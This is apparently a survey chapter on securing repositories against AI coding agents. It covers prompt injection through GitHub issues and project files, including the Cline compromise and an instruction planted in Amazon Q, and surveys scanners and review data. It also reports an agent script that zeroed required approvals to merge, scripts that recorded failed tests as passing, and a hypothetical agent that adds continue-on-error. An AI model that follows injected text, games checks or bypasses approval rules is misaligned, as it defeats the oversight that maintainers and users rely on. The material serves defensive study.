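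Someone other than Khan tried the real repository. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* traces the issue of January 28, twelve days before the disclosure, to an account whose name resembled that of GitHub's own automation. The issue's title matched a test Khan had left in public view, so the attacker had probably found it there. A few days later, the nightly runs failed in a way that Khan associates with Cacheract, Khan's own public tool for tampering with caches. This is good circumstantial evidence that an outsider had reached the release process. The blog post is based on a forensic report that an AI agent wrote, which appears in a *Claude Code transcript* (2026). The report leaves open whether the same account published version 2.3.0 or another person had obtained the tokens.

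Cline's post-mortem confirms the flaw, the failed token replacement and that "a third party" used the surviving token. It describes the agent and the cache as a route an attacker could have taken, but doesn't establish that the thief took it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also says that nobody had publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen, and Khan writes only that the publisher "presumably" used the same flaw. The Hacker News reports that the thief did take this route, which the evidence doesn't establish. This route remains the most likely explanation, since no other way to the token has come to light.

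### About 4,000 downloads

The unauthorized version differed from the previous one by a single added command. According to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the command ran after installation and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, written for the security company StepSecurity, that the version was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. Pipelines and security scanners also download packages, so this figure is not a count of victims. Microsoft noticed only a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

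Accounts differ on how dangerous the extra program was. Likhith warns that OpenClaw keeps a service running in the background, which could give an attacker lasting access to the machine. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that installing the package didn't start this service, and the official advisory rates the severity as low. The low rating fits what happened, but the same command could have installed a program that steals credentials, as the malicious Nx packages did. Cline's editor extensions, which account for most of its installations, were not affected because the team had successfully replaced those tokens.

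StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes. Unlike earlier versions, which had come from GitHub through trusted publishing with a provenance record, it came from an ordinary account and had no such record. Cline had already adopted trusted publishing, as Nx did after its own attack, but it didn't help because npm still accepted the old token. A team that switches to trusted publishing also has to disable publishing by token.

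Cline removed its AI workflows for issues and pull requests, stopped restoring caches in the workflows that publish releases, and moved its npm publishing to GitHub's short-lived identity tokens. It also promised to answer security reports faster. Khan also recommends publishing nightly versions under a separate package name and publisher account, so that an attacker who steals a nightly token can't replace the version most people install.

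### A search of 13,392 workflows

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how many other projects had similar flaws. The researchers collected AI-related actions from GitHub's marketplace and keyword searches, then found 13,392 workflows that used them in 10,792 public repositories.

Their program, TaintAWI, traces text that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, through each workflow. It looks for workflows where the text reaches an agent with tools, or where a model reads the text and a later script acts on the model's answer. It then discards cases where an effective check keeps outsiders away, such as a condition that only maintainers can start the job. A sentence telling the model to ignore injected instructions doesn't count as a check, because the same model reads both that sentence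 and the hostile text.

TaintAWI reported 519 vulnerable workflows. Wang and colleagues reviewed them all by hand and confirmed 496, a precision of 95.6%. The confirmed cases make up about 3.7% of the collected workflows. The true share may be higher, because TaintAWI missed an unknown number of flaws. The researchers found 13 of these in a sample of 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised. However, some of the 496 may be hard to exploit in practice, because analyzing files can't fully predict what happens when a workflow runs.

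Most of them also differ from Cline's. In 103 workflows, outsiders could steer an agent with tools, and in 419, a script acted on a model's answer; 26 had both problems. For example, OpenAI's repository for its Codex agent had a workflow in which Codex chose labels for new issues and a script applied them. A stranger who influences those labels causes a nuisance, which is far less serious than publishing software. Other cases are more serious, since 307 of the 496 involved running shell commands or other tools.

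Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that used each action shows large differences:

| Action | Workflows | Confirmed vulnerable | Share | Built-in limit on who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ai-inference` (GitHub) | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| `run-gemini-cli` (Google) | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| `claude-code-base-action` (Anthropic) | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| `codex-action` (OpenAI) | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
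| `claude-code-action` (Anthropic) | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The two actions with a built-in limit have the lowest shares, which suggests that safe defaults prevent many mistakes. The defaults may not explain the whole difference, because teams might also use these actions more for their own members' requests than for strangers' issues. Copying probably raised the figure for `ai-inference`, because seven of the 26 workflows whose maintainers replied to the researchers were named `summary.yml`, and all seven used that action.

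Existing scanners would have missed most of these flaws. Even after Wang and colleagues told CodeQL which inputs were prompts, it found only 76 of the 496, because it didn't trace the model's output into later scripts. The comparison favors TaintAWI, since the 496 cases came from its own reports, but this gap still makes a clean CodeQL result weak evidence that an AI workflow is safe.

Khan's difficulty in reaching Cline was not unusual either. The researchers chose 187 previously unknown flaws to report first, but 102 of the affected repositories had no private way to report them. They reported the other 85 flaws and had received 26 replies when they wrote the paper.

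### Instructions in the files an agent reads

An attacker can also reach an agent through a project's files, without opening an issue. Coding agents look for standing instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, load skills and MCP settings from the project, and read its source code and documentation as they work. Anyone who gets a change to these files merged, or persuades a developer to open an unfamiliar project, can get the agent to read their text. Developers may pay little attention to such files because they look like notes.

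AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin on two of Amazon's coding assistants, acknowledges that malicious files could be used this way. The attack needed an open chat session and a command that read the file, and the assistants could run such commands without asking the user. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise what was happening. A reviewer can't be expected to spot characters that the editor doesn't display, so teams should scan files for them.

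Some project files can run commands without involving a model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that let the software behind the Amazon Q editor plugins automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration. The user first had to confirm that they trusted the project, but developers often click through this prompt before reading anything.

The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do without asking. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) measured this in 2,660 agent setups from public repositories and found a risky setting in 409 of them (15.4%). They counted a project as an agent setup if it had at least two kinds of agent configuration.

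| Setting | Setups |
|---|---|
| MCP server package without a fixed version | 260 (9.8%) |
| Skill with broad permission to use tools | 101 (3.8%) |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 (2.5%) |

Among the 1,063 setups that used MCP, almost a quarter had a server package without a fixed version. An agent that starts such a server may run whatever its publisher released that morning. Broad command permissions are rarer but more directly relevant to prompt injection, because they remove the question to the user that might have stopped the attack. In Claude Code's settings, one can look like this:

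```json
{"permissions": {"allow": ["Bash(python:*)"]}}
```

The agent can now run any Python program without asking, including one that it has just written on a stranger's instructions. A team that only wanted the agent to run the tests can permit that one command:

```json
{"permissions": {"allow": ["Bash(python -m pytest)"]}}
```

This is narrower but still risky, because the command runs whatever code the test files contain, and an agent allowed to edit those files can change that code.

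Kapner and colleagues did not search for hidden instructions or measure any attacks, so the 15.4% is the share of setups with an exposure, whether or not anyone has compromised them. They found many of the repositories through lists and topics devoted to agent tools, and private company projects may look different. Settings can also be hard to interpret. Their scanner and a separate check both treated permission for the `find` command as permission to run anything, but Claude Code excludes the dangerous forms of that command from that permission, so the researchers had to withdraw 62 findings.

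### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an official release of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code reached users with a malicious instruction for its AI agent. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that someone had added text telling the agent to wipe the user's computer. The instruction also targeted the user's cloud resources, according to SC Media.

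The attacker got in through a GitHub token, not prompt injection. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the token was in the extension's build configuration and had too many permissions. The attacker used it to commit the code to the public repository, and the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included the code. AWS then replaced the token and released a clean version.

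AWS found that a syntax error kept the code from running and that no customer's systems were changed. The hacker told 404 Media that the commands were deliberately defective, as a warning about Amazon's "security theater". These accounts can both be true, but outsiders can't verify the motive. In either case, users were safe because the attacker's code was defective, not because a check by Amazon stopped it. A scanner for known malware may also miss an attack like this, since the destructive part is ordinary English that becomes dangerous only when an agent with access to the computer reads it.

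### Keeping strangers' text away from privileges

No known instruction or filter reliably makes a model ignore hostile text, so it is safer to assume that a prompt injection will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage it can do. An agent that reads untrusted text should have no secrets, no write access to the repository and no cache shared with release jobs. A separate job can then perform the few steps that need such access. This job should preferably not use a model, and if it does, the prompt should contain none of the untrusted text.

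The tool library could sort its issues this way:

```yaml
name: Label new issues
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions: {}
jobs:
  suggest:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      models: read
    outputs:
      label: ${{ steps.model.outputs.response }}
    steps:
      - id: model
        uses: actions/ai-inference@<commit>
        with:
          prompt: |
            Classify this issue. Answer only bug, question or feature.
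            ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
  apply:
    needs: suggest
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - env:
          LABEL: ${{ needs.suggest.outputs.label }}
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
        run: |
          case "$LABEL" in
            bug|question|feature)
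              gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
            *)
              echo "No valid label" ;;
          esac
```

The model in the `suggest` job can only return text. It has no shell, so it can't read the job's token or write to the cache. The `apply` job can change issues, but it ignores any answer other than three allowed words. A stranger can still get the model to classify a bug as a question, but a maintainer can quickly correct that.

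The list of accepted words is essential. Without it, pasting the answer directly into the script would create one of the flaws that Wang and colleagues found most often. The labels must also not authorize anything. Some projects start a privileged workflow when a maintainer adds a particular label, so an agent that can add that label can approve the workflow on a stranger's behalf.

Restricting the GitHub token is not enough for an agent that needs a shell, such as one that reproduces reported bugs. Cline had restricted its token, but the agent and the release workflow still shared a cache. A team can run such an agent in a separate repository, which has its own cache, and give the agent only a model key with a low spending limit. The release workflow should also build everything from scratch instead of restoring a cache. Short-lived credentials don't replace this separation, as the attack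 on TanStack showed.

Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's text out of the maintainers' instructions, which may help the model tell the two apart. But the agent still reads that text, so its tools and credentials need the same limits.

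## Who checks the infrastructure changes that agents submit

The tool library's issue workflow is safe only as long as nobody loosens its restrictions. A coding agent that works on the project later may add a permission or drop the list of accepted labels, and the change then arrives in a pull request among many lines of ordinary code. Soualhi and Suleiman examined how often anyone other than the author reviews or comments on pull requests like this. They looked only at merged pull requests from public projects in mid-2025 and found that roughly half of those submitted by agents had no review or comment from anyone else.

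### How the study found and matched mixed pull requests

Soualhi and Suleiman took their data from two public collections of GitHub pull requests, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M. They kept pull requests opened in June or July 2025 and merged by the end of August, in repositories with more than 100 stars. This left 26,999 pull requests. AIDev supplied 21,855, all by agents, and MOSAIC-3M supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people.

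A program sorted every changed file by its path. It counted workflows, Dockerfiles and Terraform files as infrastructure wherever they were, then set test files aside to avoid inflating either group. Some other files, such as shell scripts in a `scripts` folder, counted as infrastructure because of their location. A pull request was "dual-scope", or mixed, if it changed at least one application file and one infrastructure file. The tool library's photo feature, with its new Python code and longer Dockerfile, would be a typical case.

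Mixed pull requests, which change both application code and infrastructure, made up 4.48% of agents' pull requests in AIDev and 4.55% in MOSAIC-3M, compared with 3.30% of people's. Another 4% to 5% of agents' pull requests changed infrastructure but not the application. Pipeline files were the most common type of infrastructure in mixed pull requests, appearing in more than 70% of them.

Mixed pull requests are usually larger than others, and size alone can affect review. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore paired each one with an application-only pull request by the same agent, in the same group of programming languages and the same part of a codebase. The two had to change a similar number of application files, and either both or neither changed tests. About a third of the mixed pull requests had no suitable match, mainly because they were too large, so the results provide little evidence about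 the changes that are hardest to review. The researchers matched people's pull requests in the same way.

| Author and collection | Pairs | Formal review, application only | Formal review, mixed | Silent merge, application only | Silent merge, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.5% | 53.1% | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 52.5% | 36.2% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 72.2% | 73.4% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

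When agents' mixed pull requests were merged silently, meaning without review or comment from another person, the median time to merge was about half an hour. When a person reviewed them, it was 49.8 hours in AIDev and 15.6 hours in MOSAIC-3M. Review may not have caused all of that delay, because maintainers probably choose to review the changes that look difficult.

The study also reports that adding infrastructure delayed merging by 13.13 hours in AIDev. This is the difference between the median for mixed pull requests (16.6 hours) and the median for the others (3.5 hours). The median difference within a pair was only 0.84 hours. In MOSAIC-3M, there was no significant delay.

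### What a 63.7% reduction in odds means

According to Soualhi and Suleiman, agent authorship lowers the odds of human review by 63.7%. This figure comes from a separate comparison of 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors, who can't write to the repository. It covers pull requests of every kind, not only those that change infrastructure. In this comparison, 82.7% of people's pull requests and 63.6% of agents' received a review.

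Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Out of 100 pull requests by people, about 83 got a review and 17 did not, so the odds were 83 ÷ 17, or 4.9. For agents they were 64 ÷ 36, or 1.8, which is about 64% lower. The difference in the chance of a review was much smaller. It was 64 in 100 for agents and 83 in 100 for people, which is less than a quarter lower. The published figure also adjusts for the size of the change, its tests and the repository's popularity, but this barely alters the result.

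### Whether agent authorship is the cause

Soualhi and Suleiman call their study causal. Matching and adjustment make the comparison fairer, but several other explanations for the review gap remain.

The gap in human review may arise because agents are more common in projects that review few pull requests of any kind. The adjustment covers a repository's popularity but doesn't compare pull requests within the same repository. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests from a shared set of repositories. By its counts, at least one human reviewer took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, so the gap nearly disappears. But about 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's.

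The label "outside contributor" may also mislead. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* that Copilot's agent opens a pull request after a maintainer assigns it an issue. If the classification relied on the account that opened the pull request, work a maintainer had requested could count as an outsider's. A maintainer who asked for a change may also see less need to write a formal review of it.

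A silent merge doesn't prove that nobody read the change. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructed the history of 29,585 agent pull requests from AIDev and found that people carried out nearly all the merges. With OpenAI's tools, 76.5% of pull requests reached their outcome without a recorded review phase, but people had usually made the first commit. A developer who asks Codex for a change, reads the result and merges it leaves no record of having checked it. Codex accounted for 90% of the silent merges that Soualhi and Suleiman found in AIDev, so those merges largely reflect how one tool's users work.

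The records are also incomplete. AIDev lacked the list of changed files for 5,004 of 5,295 Claude Code pull requests in the chosen period, so the researchers had to rely on MOSAIC-3M for that agent. Both samples contain only merged pull requests and so omit every change that a reviewer stopped. The true share of reviewed changes could therefore be higher.

Finally, adding infrastructure changes to a pull request raised the rate of formal review by about 6 percentage points in AIDev but lowered it by 16 points in MOSAIC-3M. The MOSAIC-3M result is based on 80 pairs, with 45 silent merges among the mixed pull requests and 34 among the others, and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The data therefore can't show whether infrastructure makes maintainers more or less careful with agents' work, only that it doesn't reliably prompt a review.

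### When a change weakens its own tests

Maintainers may skip a review because the automated checks passed. This is risky when the pull request changes the checks. With GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` trigger, the workflow runs in the version that the pull request proposes. Suppose an agent is working on the tool library's photo upload and one test keeps failing on the runner. The agent adds the last line of this step:

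```yaml
      - name: Run the tests
        run: python -m pytest
        continue-on-error: true
```

GitHub now lets the job succeed even if the tests fail. The pull request gets a green check mark, and after the merge, so does every later pull request. An agent could get the same result by running fewer tests or removing a security scanner.

Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification and write that the passing check then offers "zero independent assurance". That is true of the altered job, but a separate workflow that the pull request doesn't change can still catch problems. An attacker can also exploit the weakness by changing a workflow so that it runs their commands on the runner. The ordinary trigger withholds secrets from an outsider's pull request, but this protection ends once a maintainer merges the changed workflow, which then runs with the repository's own rights.

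*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) studied 9,427 agent pull requests and grouped the developers involved by how much of their project's earlier work they had written or reviewed. Those who had done less were more likely to merge an agent's work without running any checks, although they presumably knew less about what the change might break.

### Pipeline changes and security changes

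Two studies from January 2026 also used AIDev, so their samples aren't independent, but they looked at outcomes that Soualhi and Suleiman did not. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) compared 2,383 agent pull requests that changed pipeline files with 31,197 that did not. Maintainers merged 67.8% of those that changed pipeline files and 71.8% of the rest. The mix of agents probably explains part of this small gap. Codex had the highest merge rates and changed configuration files least often, while maintainers merged Copilot's and Devin's pipeline changes more often than their other work.

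Ghaleb also examined 99,930 workflow runs, which succeeded 75.6% of the time for pull requests with pipeline changes and 74.9% of the time for the rest. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code and that most may not need extra scrutiny. For security, this conclusion goes too far. A successful run shows that the workflow worked, not that it is secure, and the flawed title check at Nx would also have passed. Success is also weaker evidence for pull requests with pipeline changes, since they could have changed the checks they had to pass.

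Siddiq and colleagues found that maintainers seem to slow down when a change is openly about security. They searched titles and descriptions for security pull requests by agents, checked the matches by hand, and identified 1,293. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those they had closed, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests, and took a median of 3.9 hours to decide, compared with 7 minutes for the others. The security pull requests also drew more than twice as many comments.

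Most of the difference in merge rates came from size, which the researchers measured by description length. Among pull requests with descriptions of up to 69 words, maintainers merged security changes about as often as others. Among longer ones, a gap of 7 percentage points remained. In the same repositories, people's security pull requests took longer to close than agents' (a median of 7 hours), but maintainers merged 79% of them, so a pull request that closes quickly may have been rejected.

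Changes to security settings and compliance files were the fastest kind, with a median of 52 minutes, while new security features took almost 10 hours. The settings changes may often have been simple. But a single line can make a storage bucket public or give a token write access, so even a short change may need more than a short look. Many risky infrastructure changes wouldn't appear in this study because their descriptions don't mention security. The Nx workflow, for example, was supposed to check the format of titles.

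### Review after a company doubled its output

When reviewers let agents' work through, lack of time is a more likely reason than trust. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than people's, though they reported checking both in similar ways. The best evidence that time is the reason comes from inside a company.

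*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests overall as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

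| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to roughly 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving pull requests without comment, and these approvals roughly doubled.

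When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those the company had labeled as AI-authored were just as likely to get a human review as the others, and review became rarer for everyone. This suggests that the volume of code matters more than who or what wrote it, at least where agents work under developers' names. The comparison is limited because about 90% of pull requests carried the label by the end and the company hadn't assigned it at random.

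AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review but went through no more rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Fewer human reviews did not produce an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-authored work. This is reassuring about faults that people notice quickly, but a cloud role with unnecessary permissions can work for years without giving anyone a reason to undo it. The results therefore can't settle whether automated review could replace human review, as some researchers propose. The measures also miss security incidents,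 as He and colleagues warn, and the study doesn't report on infrastructure files separately. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the pressure on reviewers may be lower elsewhere.

### An approval on record and a competent inspection

The figures from He at least separate approvals with comments from those without. An agent can also give an approval that the record attributes to a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyzes credit for lenders. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business protects its customers' data, and offered its pull-request approvals as evidence that a second person had accepted each change.

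From October 3 to 16, 2026, developers and agents made 263 merges into the main branch, not counting those from dependency bots. Every one had passed the required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that a Claude Code session had submitted through the technical lead's account. In 57 of these cases, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work, although GitHub's records listed two people as its author and approver.

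Manji, the technical lead, had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, without recording which. As a result, nobody can now tell which of the 71 approved changes a person had read, although 43 of them had reached production by mid-October. Chung and Hassan had noticed the same problem in public repositories, where the log records which account carried out a merge but not who decided on it. GitHub has since made some automated approval explicit. Since September 2026, its Copilot reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count toward a repository's approval requirement.

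The lead's account could also change the rules that applied to it. On September 29, before the team consistently enforced those rules, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. On October 1, another script misread GitHub's summary of the checks and recorded four merges as passing. Three had failed the required test, and the fourth was merged before the test started.

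Even when a real reviewer approves a change, it may not have been fully checked or fixed. One of the company's two engineers approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that might be wrong. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix. The same engineer let review agents read the code, run the tests and draft comments, then verified their findings and decided what to post. A reviewer who mainly verifies an agent's findings may miss problems the agent missed. That engineer gave themselves 3 out of 5 for having read and understood every changed line, and the other gave themselves a 4.

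The study covers one startup with a three-person engineering team, and Manji managed both the engineers and the agents. It also doesn't separate infrastructure changes from other changes. But the engineers' description of useful review applies well to infrastructure. Both said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the proposed code, such as real data or extreme values. One found that reviews added little when they only confirmed what the automated tests had shown, and the other found that they added little when they involved reading only the proposed code.

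The outside evidence for a workflow might be GitHub's documentation of its trigger, and for a cloud role it might be a list of what the deployment job actually does. A reviewer has to know that this evidence exists and take the time to look at it, but an approval doesn't record whether they did either. The owners who approved the Nx workflow followed their project's rule but missed the warning in GitHub's documentation.

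## Review practices and automated checks that reduce the risk

Suppose an agent finishes the tool library's photo feature, and its pull request changes three infrastructure files. These lines matter most for security:

```diff
 # Dockerfile
-USER 10001

 # .github/workflows/deploy.yml
 permissions:
-  contents: read
+  contents: write
 ...
+      - uses: example-org/shrink-images@v2

 # storage.tf
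+    actions   = ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"]
+    resources = ["arn:aws:s3:::tool-library-*/*"]
```

The agent had a reason for each edit. On its test machine, the service could write to the upload folder only as root. The new action shrinks the website's pictures and commits the smaller versions, so it needs write access. The last two lines let the service store photos in the `tool-library-photos` bucket. But the pattern also matches `tool-library-state`, the bucket where Terraform keeps its state file, which contains the database password.

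The functional tests pass. Several other checks can still stop these lines before they reach production, and each catches different mistakes.

### Static scanners

Checkov, Trivy and KICS all have a rule against Dockerfiles that don't set a user, so any of them would report the first edit. They would probably pass the cloud template, because rules about access rights mostly look for a bare asterisk, which stands for every resource, and the template's pattern looks narrower. A general rule also can't identify which bucket holds the password.

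The Dockerfile finding is also less urgent than it looks, because the tool library's corrected manifest sets Kubernetes to run the container as account 10001, whatever account the image specifies. A scanner that reads only the Dockerfile can't detect that setting.

In *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) measured how much scanners miss in Kubernetes files. They started from secure manifests and introduced one violation at a time, covering 79 security recommendations in 241 files. A scanner got credit for a recommendation if it flagged the right line in at least one file. The table shows the five best of the ten scanners.

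| Scanner | Detected, of 79 | Access rights (26) | Pod security (33) | Network policy (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 43 (54%) | 12 | 22 | 0 |
| Trivy | 42 (53%) | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Polaris | 41 (52%) | 7 | 23 | 2 |
| Kubescape | 34 (43%) | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Checkov | 30 (38%) | 5 | 18 | 0 |

The other five scanners detected between 24% and 32%. Having more rules didn't guarantee a better result; Kubescape has 262 and Polaris has 44. The percentages count every recommendation equally, so they don't show how much of the danger a scanner covers. But access rights, where an attacker can gain the most, were a weak point for all of them.

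The scanners also rated severity differently. A container whose file system isn't read-only got the lowest rating from Kubesec and the highest from kube-score. For 20 of the recommendations, the ratings differed by at least 5 points on a 10-point scale. A pipeline that blocks only "critical" findings may therefore stop a manifest with one scanner and let it through with another.

Official guidance is more consistent but spread across several documents. Krieger and colleagues compared eight guides, including those from the US National Security Agency, the US Defense Information Systems Agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and counted 190 distinct recommendations. The CIS benchmark for Kubernetes has 131 recommendations, and the other guides add more than 50. No two organizations contradicted each other, although the Kubernetes project's two checklists give opposite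 advice on memory limits. Only 67 recommendations concern settings that appear in workload manifests. Most of the others apply to the cluster itself, so scanning the project's files can't check them.

### Scanners for workflows

Workflow files need other tools. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) tests nine scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. A manual inspection of 54 of these workflows found 448 weaknesses, 330 of which were actions or other dependencies not pinned to a specific version. The table compares the scanners' results with those of the manual inspection.

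| Scanner | Type of weakness | Reports that were correct | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| poutine | Seven types, including injection and excess permissions | 57% | 11% |
| zizmor | The same seven types | 23% | 59% |
| scorecard | Injection, excess permissions, privileged triggers | 61% | 60% |
| semgrep | Injection | 73% | 57% |
| scharf | Unpinned dependencies | 99% | 90% |
| zizmor | Unpinned dependencies | 100% | 14% |

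For the tool library, scharf would very likely report the action tagged `v2`, and it can automatically replace the tag with a commit hash. Zizmor or scorecard might flag the write permission, but neither can determine whether shrinking pictures justifies it.

Fares and colleagues recommend that every project start with poutine and actionlint. The two tools produce few reports, but poutine missed 89% of the weaknesses it was supposed to cover, and actionlint missed the injection flaws in the sample. Houwing expected actionlint to catch the injection flaw at Nx, so it evidently detects some forms and not others. A team that wants to prevent a similar flaw would do better to add zizmor or scorecard and spend some time sorting out false alarms. Both typically take about a quarter of a second or less per workflow, so they add little delay.

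These percentages are rough because the 54 workflows contained only 14 injection flaws (in five files) and three privileged triggers. The scanners were versions from the first half of 2025, and their rules have probably changed since.

### Repairs that satisfy the scanner

Long scanner reports are tedious to work through, so teams may be tempted to have a model fix everything. *LLMSecConfig* (Ye, Le and Babar, 2025) describes a system that does this for Kubernetes. It runs Checkov, then gives a model the findings together with the source code and documentation of the rules the file broke. The model rewrites the file, Checkov scans it again, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

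Ye and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 configuration files from popular projects, each with at least one finding. With Mistral Large 2, 94.3% of the files passed every Checkov rule after repair, compared with 40.2% with GPT-4o-mini. Mistral Large 2 took about three rounds per file on average, and the repairs rarely introduced new findings.

"Repaired" here means that Checkov reported no remaining problems. Ye and colleagues say their system preserves the application's function, but they checked only whether the files had valid syntax and passed Checkov, and never started the applications. Added protections can keep an application from running, as they did in McCune's test. A file that passes Checkov can also have many other flaws, as Checkov's 38% result in Krieger's test shows.

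Part of the success came from giving the model the source code of the rules used to check its repairs. With Checkov's findings and the documentation but without that source code, Mistral's pass rate was only 65.2%. Some repairs also require changing more than one setting. For example, Ye and colleagues note that a setting that stops a process from gaining extra rights conflicts with one of Linux's administrator capabilities, so a correct repair has to change both. Automatic repair is useful for producing a draft, but the draft needs a test deployment and the same review as any other change.

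### A preview of the cloud changes

A Terraform template describes the desired result, so a reviewer can't always tell from the file what will happen to existing resources. `terraform plan` compares the template with those resources and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. It also fills in variables, so the reviewer sees actual names and addresses.

A preview is best at revealing side effects. Changing one property of a database can force Terraform to delete it and create an empty one. The change may look harmless in the template, but the plan shows it as a replacement. For the photo feature, the plan would show that the web service gets a new access policy, but not which buckets match the pattern, so someone still has to notice that the state bucket is among them.

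Checkov and Trivy can scan a saved Terraform plan as well as the template, so they can check values that the template leaves to variables. The pipeline should then apply that same plan, so that Terraform makes the changes the reviewer saw. The plan file needs protection because it can contain passwords in plain text.

Creating a Terraform plan isn't always safe, because a template can make Terraform run an outside program while it prepares the plan. If a pipeline uses a cloud credential to create a plan for a stranger's pull request, it may run the stranger's code with that credential. A person should read such a change first, and the pipeline should create the plan with a read-only credential.

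### Named owners for sensitive files

The infrastructure changes also have to reach someone who understands them. On GitHub, the tool library can assign owners by path in a CODEOWNERS file:

```text
/.github/     @tool-library/pipeline
Dockerfile    @tool-library/containers
*.tf          @tool-library/cloud
```

The team also has to turn on the branch rule that requires an owner's approval, because without it GitHub only requests a review from the owners. If the CODEOWNERS file is in the `.github` folder, the first line protects it too, so an agent can't remove an owner without approval. The list should also cover manifests, ignore files, agents' instruction and MCP files, and the dependency list and lockfile, where each new package should get its own approval.

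Path ownership sends a change to the owners of the affected files even if nobody notices that it is risky. The photo feature's pull request goes to the pipeline owners because it touches a workflow, even if its description mentions only pictures. But the rule helps only if the owners know the risks of their files, and a lack of that knowledge was the problem at Nx.

To prevent approvals like those at Bashi AI, an owner's agent should work under a separate account that can't approve changes to owned files or edit the rules. If different people own different files, each may approve one part without considering how the parts work together.

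### The specialist's questions

A specialist should therefore look at all the infrastructure changes in a pull request together. Four questions cover most of what matters, and the photo feature gives these answers:

| Question | Dockerfile | Workflow | Cloud template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach this? | Anyone who can upload a photo | Whoever controls the new action | Anyone who breaks into the web service |
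| With which rights? | Root, unless the manifest sets another account | Write access to the repository | Reading and replacing files in every matching bucket |
| Using which secret? | The database password given to the service | The GITHUB_TOKEN and the deployment credentials | The web service's cloud identity |
| What happens if it is abused? | The attacker can alter the service's code | The next release can contain malicious code | The attacker can read the database password or corrupt Terraform's records |

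The third column includes the deployment credentials because the new action would run in the same job as the deployment. The fourth column depends on the name of the state bucket, which isn't in the pull request. A person who manages the cloud account would know the name, but an AI reviewer could find it only with access to the account or a good description of it.

The repairs are short. The specialist asks the agent to restore the `USER` line and give that account ownership of the upload folder. The pictures can be shrunk before anyone commits them, so the workflow needs neither the action nor the write permission. The template should name the one bucket the service uses:

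```hcl
resources = ["arn:aws:s3:::tool-library-photos/*"]
```

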